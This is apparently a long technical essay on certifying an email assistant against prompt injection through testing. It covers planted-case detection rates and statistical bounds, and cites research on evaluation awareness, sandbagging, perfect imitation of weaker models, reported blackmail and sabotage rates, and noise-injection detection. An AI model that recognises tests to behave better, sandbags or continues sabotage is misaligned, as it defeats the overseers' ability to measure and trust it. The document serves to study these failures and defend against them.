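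With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many document openings, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools for examining a model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only prompts.

The benchmark does not measure false accusations. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct, so it could make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. Some guesses counted as wrong may have been true, because the original Llama model had quirks of its own that the researchers did not remove.

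### From planted cases to a bound

The detection rate of a marker script is easier to measure, because a tester can create many runs in which the assistant complies with little effort. The simplest method is to add a fake forwarding request to a log and see whether the script finds it, but this tests only the search. Privately instructing the assistant to obey any planted message also tests the tools and the logging. Training the assistant to obey such messages takes more work, but the test then needs no special instruction.

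An assistant with such an instruction or training may not comply every time. The tester should read each run and count only those in which the assistant complied. Otherwise, true passes will be counted as misses, and the estimate of *d* will be too low.

Suppose the tester confirms compliance in 60 runs and the marker appears in 54 of them. The best single estimate of *d* is 0.9, but the true rate could be lower. The 95% lower limit is the value of *d* that would produce 54 or more detections only 5% of the time. If *X* is the number of detections in 60 independent runs, the limit is the solution of

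P(*X* ≥ 54) = 0.05

which is *d* ≈ 0.81. The zero-failure bound limits θ*d* to 0.99% after 300 clean probes. Dividing one limit by the other gives

θ ≤ 0.0099 / 0.81 ≈ 1.2%

Each of the two limits has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most their sum, 10%, so the tester can state the combined limit with at least 90% confidence. For 95% confidence, the tester can allow each limit a 2.5% chance of error, which raises the bound on θ to about 1.5%.

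| Planted cases detected | 95% lower limit on *d* | Limit on θ after 300 clean probes | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 | 0.95 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 54 of 60 | 0.81 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 30 of 60 | 0.39 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 6 of 60 | 0.04 | 22% | 2.2% |

Once the script has caught most of the planted cases, adding more makes little difference. If it caught 540 out of 600, the limit after 300 clean probes would fall only from 1.2% to 1.1%. Running more clean probes would lower it much further.

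But the calculation assumes that the planted cases have the same mix of forms as the assistant's natural compliance. Suppose the assistant forwards the invoice in 50 of the 60 planted runs and copies it into a reply in the other ten. The script catches all 50 forwards and four of the ten copies, 54 in total. If natural compliance is split evenly between forwards and copies, the true detection rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is below the supposed lower limit of 0.81.

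The error is larger if the assistant complies in ways that nobody planted and the script can't detect. If these account for half of all natural compliance, the limit on θ doubles to 2.4%. If they account for nine-tenths, it rises to about 12%. Results from the 60 planted cases can't reveal this error.

### Do planted cases resemble natural ones?

Software testers have compared artificial faults, called mutants, with real ones, and the results are fairly encouraging. Just's *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* describes experiments with 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much code they ran. According to figures Hill cites from this work, common kinds of mutant were coupled to 73% of the real faults, meaning roughly that tests that detect the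 mutants would also detect the fault. No mutant was coupled to 17% of the real faults.

Petrović and colleagues also found evidence of coupling in serious past bugs at Google. Mutation testing would have revealed gaps in the tests when developers introduced the bugs, and the tests added with the fixes filled those gaps.

However, a typical mutant may not resemble a real fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* examined 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults, and found strong coupling for only 9.92% of the mutants. A mutation score can therefore depend largely on mutants that have little to do with real faults.

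Planted faults can also be too hard to detect. Andrews (2005) found that machine-made mutants were similar to real faults, but that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. A detection rate based on a tester's own clever examples may therefore be lower than the rate for real faults.

Planted cases for a marker script need to resemble natural ones only in what the assistant does, because a search of the forwarding log gives the same result whether the assistant obeyed because of its training, a private instruction or a stranger's clever wording. The cause matters much more for activation classifiers and other methods that examine a model's internals, because the way researchers plant a behaviour can leave its own traces in those internals.

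*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found traces of finetuning in 33 altered models by comparing their activations with those of the original models. Training on one narrow behaviour made these traces artificially strong compared with those left by ordinary training, which covers many subjects at once. An auditing method that works on these models may therefore fail on one that acquired the same behaviour through ordinary training.

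In a later experiment, more realistic training often made a behaviour harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes 61 models trained to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success rates of methods for examining the models' internals still varied widely. These methods often did worse when the researchers had blended the quirk into the developer's original training data, and generally much worse on new models trained to imitate the altered ones.

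In AuditBench, the agent's success also depended on how researchers had trained the models. Across all the tools, it found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a flaw that arose naturally, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways.

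Some checks can detect a poor planted case. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compare each altered model with the original. The altered model should show the planted behaviour when triggered and not otherwise. It should also keep its general knowledge and conversational ability. On unrelated tasks, its written reasoning and activations should look like the original's.

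Many existing models do badly on these checks. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. The models' written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the original model's. Retraining them with a different method raised the score considerably.

In 19 models like those of Szablewski and colleagues, one method of reading a model's internals was better at finding the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Crude training can therefore make a planted behaviour harder to find by damaging the model, or easier to find by leaving strong traces, so a detection rate from artificial models may be too high or too low. An altered model that passes all these checks is otherwise like the original, but its planted behaviour may still differ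 from one that arose by accident.

A tester also needs to separate the effect of the planted behaviour from the side effects of extra training. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for an audit that looks for benchmark questions a model has already seen in training. The researchers trained models on 100 of the audit's 200 questions and left out the rest. Because the extra training often lowered scores on everything, they compared the change in scores on the trained questions with the change on the others. The email assistant's tester could train a second copy on harmless messages only. If a classifier flags both copies, it may be detecting the extra training rather than the compliance.

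The most direct check uses compliance that nobody planted. A tester can have people read a random sample of runs, collect those in which the assistant complied, and see how many the script caught. This method can still miss compliance that the readers don't recognise. It is also slow. If the assistant complies in 1% of runs, people would have to read about 6,000 runs to find 60 cases.

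## Systems that have adapted to the test

Suppose the tester measures the script's detection rate, *d*, with planted cases, and the developer then retrains the email assistant because it failed several probes. The script hasn't changed, but the old value of *d* may no longer apply, because the training may have changed how the assistant complies as well as how often.

### Training against the marker

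Suppose the assistant originally complies in 10% of probes, forwarding the invoice in 8% and copying it into a reply in 2%. A script that searches only the forwarding log therefore has a detection rate of 0.8. The developer then penalises every forwarding request to an outside address. Forwarding falls to 0.1% of probes, but copying stays at 2%.

The assistant is safer than it was, but the script now catches only one case of compliance in 21. The assistant has a 74% chance of passing 300 probes in a row. If it does, a tester who still believed that *d* was 0.8 would put the upper limit on compliance at 1.2%, when the true rate is 2.1%.

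Training can also remove the marker by making a system less useful. In 2026, an independent researcher trained several small open models to resist injected instructions, and counted a model as resisting if it didn't call the attacker's tool. Mistral Nemo's resistance rose by 82 percentage points. Suspicious of such a large rise, the researcher tested the model on 89 ordinary prompts with no injection. It had called a tool on 65 of them before the training, but did so on only one afterwards. The model had almost stopped using tools, so the marker had almost no chance to appear.

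A Llama model passed the same check. Training raised its resistance from 22.2% to 84.4%, and it still acted on all 89 clean prompts. In the 90 attack runs, it called the tool the user's task required 73 times, obeyed the attacker 14 times, and declined in words three times. Against unfamiliar kinds of attack with unfamiliar tools, it resisted only 52.1% of the time, but that was 37.5 points better than before training.

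The clean-prompt check is easy to run, and any test that rewards inaction needs one. But it recorded only whether the models acted, not whether they did the task correctly. It also wouldn't expose the retrained email assistant, which still uses all its tools and copies invoices into replies.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied training on cases that resemble a test. The test scenarios gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, and the model misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3%, and nearly tripling this material lowered it to about 1%.

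Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

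The team got the same improvement on the test from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised a user about an ethical dilemma, and the model trained on these conversations did better on the audits. Two models can therefore have nearly the same test score when only one has improved more widely, so a tester needs some scenarios that the developer has not trained on or copied.

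### Recognising a test

A system that recognises a test may behave better during it. Suppose the email assistant obeys 5% of planted messages in real inboxes, but recognises 80% of mock inboxes as tests and ignores the planted messages in those. If it still obeys 5% of the messages in the other mock inboxes, it will comply in only 1% of probes. Even a script that detects every case of compliance during the test would then measure a rate of about 1%, well below the 5% in real inboxes.

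Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model beat the older ones.

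The results broadly match those of a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, in which the best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), that model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

Some of this ability may consist of recognising a writing style. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts of real use, and all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would account for none.

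A model that answers correctly when asked whether it is being tested may never consider the question otherwise. Li and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking doesn't reveal whether a model recognised the test while it was answering the original prompt.

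One sign is that a model remarks, unprompted, that it may be in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports such remarks in 10–15% of audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, up from 1–3% for earlier models. More training of the same kind can raise the rate. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes a study in which the rate nearly doubled between two versions of an open model that differed only by about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning.

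A model's failure to mention testing is weak evidence that it has not recognised a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes this limit in its own comparison of how often the model mentions testing in evaluations and in real use. The two rates were similar except in a jailbreak test.

Activations can reveal that a model recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues used a Llama model's activations to train classifiers that separated test prompts from real ones. The classifiers also correctly identified existing safety tests, which suggests that those tests look artificial to the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that activations distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

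Anthropic used similar evidence in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises the card as finding that, in about 29% of transcripts, the model's activations suggested it was considering whether it was in a test.

| Sign of recognition | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
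| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Excluding unclear cases, 7.6% of turns showed some sign of recognition, but only 1.1% showed it in the text, so someone reading only the text would have found about one case in seven. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 likewise describes rates of recognition as significant and "not always verbalized".

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

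None of these measurements shows that models behave differently because they recognise a test. Researchers can investigate this by weakening the activations associated with recognition and seeing whether behaviour changes.

When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned testing less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that this is expected if the model's good behaviour partly depended on recognising the test.

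Changing activations might also make a model misbehave simply by disturbing it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card that addresses this objection. Suppressing one direction in the activations that distinguished tests from conversations moderately increased misbehaviour. Random changes had substantially smaller effects, so disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But suppressing the other directions associated with recognising tests also had little effect, so the result depends on which direction the researchers suppress.

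Elsewhere the effect is small or absent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison that tested whether 25 models carried out requests more readily when they appeared to be observed. The difference exceeded 1% in only five models.

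A test can also be too pessimistic if the model recognizes it. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may carry out a harmful request more readily if the consequences seem unreal. For example, an assistant might forward an obviously fake invoice but protect a real one.

Preventing a model from mentioning the test does not necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add a harmless annotation to code more often in tests than in use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a difference of 7.0% remained. In a smaller model, it was 65.3%. Because these models were trained to behave differently in tests, the figures don't show how common this is in other models.

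A less invasive approach is to make the test more realistic. One assessment checked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for sabotage of AI safety research. The models did little better than chance at distinguishing transcripts from its simulated environment from real ones. None of the four sabotaged the research, although two often refused to take part. This is better evidence than a pass on an obviously artificial test. But those transcripts came from ordinary tasks, and the sabotage scenarios may have been easier to recognise as tests.

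The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a later round of such tests, which also found no unprompted sabotage. That result did not cover whether models would continue sabotage already under way, which another test in the round checked. Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that whether a model recognized a test depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Someone testing the email assistant might therefore do better to check that a real user would ask for the task than to add more convincing emails to the inbox.

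### Limiting the cues

In a February 2026 proposal, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tries to stop models from using the cues that reveal a test. The proposal starts from a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let *I* be the amount of information that everything the system reads carries about which setting it is in, and let the harm from one action range from 0 to *B*. Then

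|average harm in use − average harm in tests| ≤ *B*√(2*I*)

A system can't respond to a difference it has no information about, so if *I* is zero, it must behave the same way in both settings. *I* is measured in nats, and one yes-or-no answer carries about 0.69 nats. The formula treats the two settings as equally likely and requires the same action to be equally harmful in both. The paper lets the harm depend on the setting, but the limit can then fail even for a system that behaves identically in both.

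For compliance, a run counts as 1 if the assistant complies and 0 if it doesn't, so *B* is 1. If the only cue lets the assistant guess the setting correctly 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02, and its compliance rate in use can be up to 20 percentage points higher than in tests. If it can guess correctly 90% of the time, *I* is about 0.37 and the limit is 86 points. Even the 20-point limit is far larger than the 1% uncertainty that remains after 300 clean probes with a perfect script.

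Nobody can calculate *I* for long, realistic inputs, so Santos-Grueiro uses a substitute. A small classifier learns to tell the two settings apart from the model's final layer of activations. At the same time, training adjusts the model so that the classifier fails but the model can still do its task. The strength of this adjustment can be varied.

Santos-Grueiro tried the method on a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with three behaviours that depended on a cue.

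| Behaviour and cue | Model | Did the behaviour stop? | Did the classifier fall to chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim for a flat-earther | Qwen | Yes, at the highest pressure | Yes, at a lower pressure |
| | Llama | Yes, but it returned at higher pressure | Yes, at a higher pressure |
| Writing insecure code in a certain year | Qwen | No | No |
| | Llama | Yes, but it returned at higher pressure | No |
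| Revealing a secret in debug mode | Qwen | Yes | Yes, at about the same pressure |
| | Llama | Yes, but it returned for a while | No |

The behaviour stopped at some pressure in five of the six cases, and the models could often still do their tasks. In all three Llama cases, though, the behaviour returned under stronger pressure. The classifier's accuracy also didn't reliably indicate whether the behaviour had stopped. In Qwen's flat-earther case, accuracy had fallen to chance while the behaviour continued, and in all three Llama cases the behaviour first stopped while the classifier could still detect the cue.

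The experiments also only loosely resemble the problem they are meant to solve. The cues were a persona, a date and a debug setting, none of which was a realistic difference between a test and real use. Santos-Grueiro measured each behaviour by searching the reply to a fixed prompt for particular text, which is itself a marker test. The paper presents the method as a way to make such behaviour harder to sustain, not as a guarantee of removing it.

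### Exact imitation

A system can also pass a test by sandbagging, which *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) defines as strategic underperformance initiated by either the developer or the system. An email assistant that appears unable to use its forwarding tool will pass the forwarding test. Testers usually check for inability by openly asking the assistant to forward something, but this check fails if the assistant underperforms there too.

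*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), a theoretical paper, works out what happens in the extreme case, where a system imitates a weaker one perfectly. The argument has three steps.

1. *An observer's verdict depends only on the distinctions the observer can draw.* If two inputs look the same to a system, it must give them the same reply. The same is true of a tester, who must give the same verdict on two replies that look the same. Mahran represents each observer by a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups that the observer can't tell apart.
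2. *A system that draws finer distinctions can behave as though it did not.* If each of its groups lies inside one of the weaker system's groups, it can work out which of the larger groups an input belongs to. It can then give the weaker system's reply.
3. *Exact imitation is therefore invisible to any behavioural evaluator.* If the stronger system does this for every input, the two systems behave identically. No tester who sees only behaviour can tell them apart, however perceptive the tester is.

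For example, there might be four invoices, each for £100 or £200 and either genuine or forged. A weak system can read the amount but can't spot a forgery. A strong system can do both, but imitates the weak one.

| Invoice | Weak system distinguishes | Strong system distinguishes | Reply from either system |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100, genuine | £100 | £100, genuine | "£100" |
| £100, forged | £100 | £100, forged | "£100" |
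| £200, genuine | £200 | £200, genuine | "£200" |
| £200, forged | £200 | £200, forged | "£200" |

Knowing exactly which invoices are forged doesn't help the tester, because both systems give the same four replies. Testing all four invoices a thousand times wouldn't change the odds that the tester is dealing with one system rather than the other.

A system can hide an ability it has, but it can't fake one it lacks if the tester tries both genuine invoices. Suppose a third system can spot forgeries but can't read amounts. The two genuine invoices look the same to it, so it must give the same reply to both and will get at least one amount wrong. A tester who treated wrong answers as a sign of concealment would therefore accuse this honest system and clear the imitator.

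The result matters most for claims that a system *cannot* do something. An assistant that behaved like a harmless one on every possible input would do no harm unless someone changed it, but a tester never tries every input. If the tester tries only the first three invoices, the strong system can match the weak one on those and do something entirely different with the forged £200 invoice.

### What the theory assumes

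Mahran assumes that a system carries no memory from one probe to the next, so the same input always gets the same reply. Testers can roughly meet this condition by starting every run from a fresh copy, but the proofs don't cover an assistant that saves a rule today and applies it next month.

Language models also choose their words partly at random. Mahran treats the random choice as part of the input, but a tester can't always hold it fixed. The third system could then guess the amount, with at most a one in four chance of getting both genuine invoices right. If the tester tries each invoice five times, the chance that every guess is right is at most one in 1,024.

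The imitator must also know how the weaker system would reply, at least in ways the tester can detect. If it gets this wrong, its replies will differ from the weaker system's, but that doesn't prove concealment, because some honest system could have produced the same replies. The tester needs independent evidence of how an honest weak system behaves, such as a real one for comparison.

The theorem proves that a suitable set of replies exists, but not that a particular system can work them out. This is easy for four invoices, but reproducing every mistake of a weaker model across thousands of varied tasks could be much harder than doing the tasks well. Mahran doesn't estimate how much harder. The theorem therefore establishes a limit on what behavioural tests can prove, but it isn't evidence that any current model can imitate another exactly.

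### When the imitation is imperfect

A tester can detect any flaws in the imitation only on inputs where the two systems' replies look different to that tester. Suppose the strong system slips on 2% of inputs and the tester has the real weak system for comparison. A random sample of 300 inputs then has a 99.8% chance of including at least one slip. But if the slip is a change of tone and the script reads only the amount, the script will miss it no matter how many inputs are tested. An oracle that also checks tone could detect it.

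Existing models are imperfect at this. Mahran discusses a 2025 experiment in which researchers told models to underperform while another model monitored their reasoning and answers. Among attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models didn't know they were being monitored and 16–36% when they did.

Training can make a model better at imitating a weaker one than instructions can. In the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, sandbagging models were harder to detect when they had learned to imitate a real weaker model, and investigators who relied on transcripts and prompts missed them.

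The theorem applies only to a system that stays the same, so a tester who can alter the model has more options. In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise should make an honest model perform worse, but it may disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before it destroys the model's ability.

They compared each model's best score with noise to its score without. For models trying to do well, the best noisy score was at most 1.14 times the original. For sandbagging models, it was between 1.18 and 10.3 times the original. The method also worked on a model that nobody had told to underperform. Mistral Large had read a note saying its developer would not deploy it if it did too well at mathematics, and its best noisy score was about 1.5 times the original.

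Later work was less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar noise method only after their game had ended, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The method showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have changed the game's result.

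## What a certificate can say

No behavioural test can rule out an exact imitation of a harmless assistant, but the company may still want its tester to sign a certificate. Here, a *certificate* is a written claim about a system, together with the claim's scope, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim.

Bernot, in *Testing Against Formal Specifications*, explains why the assumptions belong in the document. Bernot treats a test as a combination of three things: a set of hypotheses about the program, a set of test data and an oracle. The tester should choose them so that

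hypotheses + success on the tests ⇔ correctness

The hypotheses account for everything the program could do that the tester didn't try, so stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests. A tester who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests. Testing every possible input leaves hardly any need for hypotheses, but the tester can rarely finish.

Bernot observes that testers usually leave their hypotheses unstated. He also notes that the statement "if the hypotheses hold and the tests succeed, the system is correct" remains true when a hypothesis is false. A tester who relies on a false hypothesis can therefore sign a logically valid certificate that is useless to the company.

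### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Extra premise | What could support the premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No marker appeared in these runs | The planted messages arrived, the script worked, and the tester reported every run | Saved logs, and known cases that should fail and pass in each batch |
| 2. The marker rate is below *x* on this mix of probes | The runs are independent random draws from that mix, and the assistant did not change | A program that draws the probes, and a fresh copy of the assistant for each run |
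| 3. The compliance rate is below *y* on this mix | The script detects at least a known share of the assistant's own compliance | Planted cases, and people who read a random sample of passes |
| 4. The assistant will not comply in use | Real messages resemble the probes, the assistant behaves no better in tests, and the rate is low enough for the number of messages | Probes built from real mail, and monitoring after release |
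| 5. The assistant cannot comply | No possible input leads to compliance | Removal of the tools it would need, or a proof about the software around it |

Each of the first four claims also needs the premises in the rows above it. The tester can get from the first claim to the second with the zero-failure bound, and from the second to the third with a measured detection rate. No number of passes can establish the fifth claim, which needs a different kind of evidence.

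The fourth claim is much harder to support than the third, partly because of the number of messages. Suppose the company receives 100,000 hostile messages a year and wants a 95% chance that the assistant obeys none of them. The assistant's compliance rate would have to be below about one in two million. Even with a script that misses nothing, the tester would need about 5.8 million clean probes to show this with 95% confidence.

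Attackers can also change their messages when they see what works, so a mix of probes that matches this year's mail may not match next year's. Developers therefore combine tests with other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulations of deployment, and adversarial audits.

### A certificate for the email assistant

A certificate for the third claim might look like this. The figures are invented.

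> **Claim.** With 95% confidence, version 4.2 of the assistant acts on the planted instruction in fewer than 0.16% of runs when it reads a message from probe set B.
>
> **Scope.** The claim covers one model, prompt, set of tools and mail system, and lapses if any of these changes. Set B consists of emails and calendar invitations in English that ask the assistant to disclose an invoice.
>
> **Oracle.** A script searches every outgoing email and invitation for three markers, which are the invoice file, number and total.
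>
> **Evidence.** The script found no marker in 3,000 probes. It found a marker in 54 of 60 planted runs in which reviewers had confirmed compliance.
>
> **Assumptions.**
>
> 1. The assistant read the planted message in every run. The logs record this.
> 2. The probes and planted runs are independent, the probes are random draws from set B, and each run started from a fresh copy of the assistant. The test program enforces this.
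> 3. The tester fixed the number of probes in advance and ran no others on this version.
> 4. The tester discarded no runs, whether for false alarms or any other reason.
> 5. The script detects the assistant's own compliance at least as often as it detects planted compliance. Reviewers read 500 of the clean runs and found no compliance.
>
> **Not covered.** The claim does not cover real use, instructions to do anything other than disclose an invoice, or the assistant's actions after the run ends.

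The tester can check the first four assumptions from records. The fifth is a judgement, and the 500 clean runs give it only limited support. Even if the reviewers miss nothing, those runs only put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the rate of covert compliance, nearly four times the limit in the claim.

The tester could instead drop the fifth assumption and rely on the reviewers. The script's results give an upper bound on the rate of compliance that leaves a marker, and the reviewers' results give one for compliance that doesn't. The two bounds add up to about 0.9% at the same confidence level. This claim is weaker, and it assumes that the reviewers would recognise any compliance they read. The company can decide which assumption is easier to believe only if the certificate states both.

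### Very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers have long needed far lower limits than these. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider systems whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

In one of their calculations, the permitted probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is 10 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours. An engineer who ran one copy until it failed would expect to wait about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the expected wait for the first failure would still be about 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

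Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli use an earlier experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive input but that engineers can test very quickly. If an input arrives once a month in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They don't think this helps with real-time systems such as flight controls, which may handle ten inputs a second.

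The email assistant is closer to the exception, because the company can run many copies at once. If a probe takes 30 seconds, 1,000 copies complete three million probes in about 25 hours. Three million clean probes would put the marker rate below one in a million, so computing time is not the main obstacle.

The main obstacle is the oracle, the means of deciding whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli point out that this decision often takes longer than producing the answer. To claim that the *compliance* rate is below one in a million, the tester would need to know that compliance the script can't detect is at least that rare. Neither sixty planted cases nor another three million clean probes can establish this.

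### A probability of correctness

In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) tried to draw a stronger conclusion from tests. Hamlet distinguished a program that is unlikely to fail in use from one that is probably correct, meaning that no input makes it fail. The first claim depends on how often each input occurs in use, which testers often don't know. Large programs also handle many special cases with separate code, so good behaviour on common inputs may not be evidence about rare ones.

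To avoid these problems, Hamlet borrowed a theorem from Leslie Valiant's work on machine learning. The theorem shows that after enough random draws from a collection of several kinds of object, one can be confident that any kinds not yet seen make up only a small part of the collection. Hamlet treated runs of a program as the objects, with success and failure as the kinds, and concluded that a program with a long enough clean record is probably correct.

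The theorem limits how common unseen failures are but doesn't rule them out, so that conclusion doesn't follow. A program that fails on one input in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If the tester initially thought the program was equally likely to be this one or a correct one, 1,000 clean tests would raise the probability that it is correct to barely above 50%. The tester can't calculate that probability without a starting belief like this, which Hamlet had hoped to avoid.

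Hamlet's paper also contains an analogy that fits marker tests. Someone draws balls from an urn with a magnet, finds that they are all silver in colour, and concludes that the rest are too. But the urn contains both steel and brass balls, and the magnet picks up only the steel ones. Hamlet was describing how test inputs can fail to reach some parts of a program. A script that searches only the forwarding log has a similar bias, because more runs won't make it detect an invoice in a reply.

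### Lower and upper limits on a leak

A test that finds a problem sets a lower limit on how bad the system is, but a certificate of safety needs an upper limit. Privacy research provides both limits for the same quantity.

*ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that answer questions using confidential examples in their prompts, such as patient records. Some methods of protecting those examples satisfy *differential privacy*. In its simplest form, it guarantees that replacing one record with another changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of *e*^ε. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less anyone can learn about a single record.

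The team's audit estimates ε from below:

1. The auditor makes a *canary*, a record that is easy to recognise, such as a random string of characters.
2. In each run, the test program includes the canary in the confidential data with a probability of one half.
3. The auditor sends a question designed to reveal the canary, and guesses from the answer whether it was there.
4. Over many runs, the auditor calculates a detection rate, *d*, and a false-alarm rate, *f*.

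The lower limit on ε is then the larger of

ln(*d*/*f*) and ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*))

These are the logarithms of the two factors by which a marker raises the odds of compliance and a pass lowers them. If the auditor detects 90% of canaries with a false-alarm rate of 10%, both factors are 9, and ε must be at least about 2.2, ignoring sampling error. A correct proof that a method's ε is at most 1 would guarantee that neither factor exceeds about 2.7, whatever question the auditor asked.

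A weak audit can make a leaky system look safe. One of the defences that Choi and colleagues tested had no mathematical guarantee and used GPT-5 to check each answer for leaked information. An ordinary prompt-injection attack did little better than guessing against it, but the team's own questions fully revealed the canary's presence. Someone who had tried only the first attack would have reported the leaky defence as safe.

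A proof of differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, but the proven limit on leakage can be far above the real amount, and the protected systems in the study gave noticeably worse answers than unprotected ones. A programming error can also invalidate the guarantee. An audit is therefore still useful, because a measured lower limit above the proven upper limit would show that something was wrong.

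Differential privacy could limit what the email assistant's reply reveals about any one email, but that would make it hard to write a useful summary. It wouldn't certify the assistant against planted instructions, because a stranger could still get it to delete a file.

### Proofs about software

A formal proof can reduce the upper limit to zero for the failures it covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Some of the proofs show that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

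Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzzer tries only a sample of inputs. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes, so fuzzing could never cover as many inputs as a proof of this kind does.

Memory errors suit this method because the same definition of an error applies to almost any program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs, by contrast, as behaviour that breaks the implicit rules for how a particular program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can't cover such a rule until someone writes it down.

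*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a run in which Claude formalised the code of a software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real but say that this kind of run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. A checked proof applies only to its own model of the program and its own specification, and they think writing good specifications is now the bottleneck.

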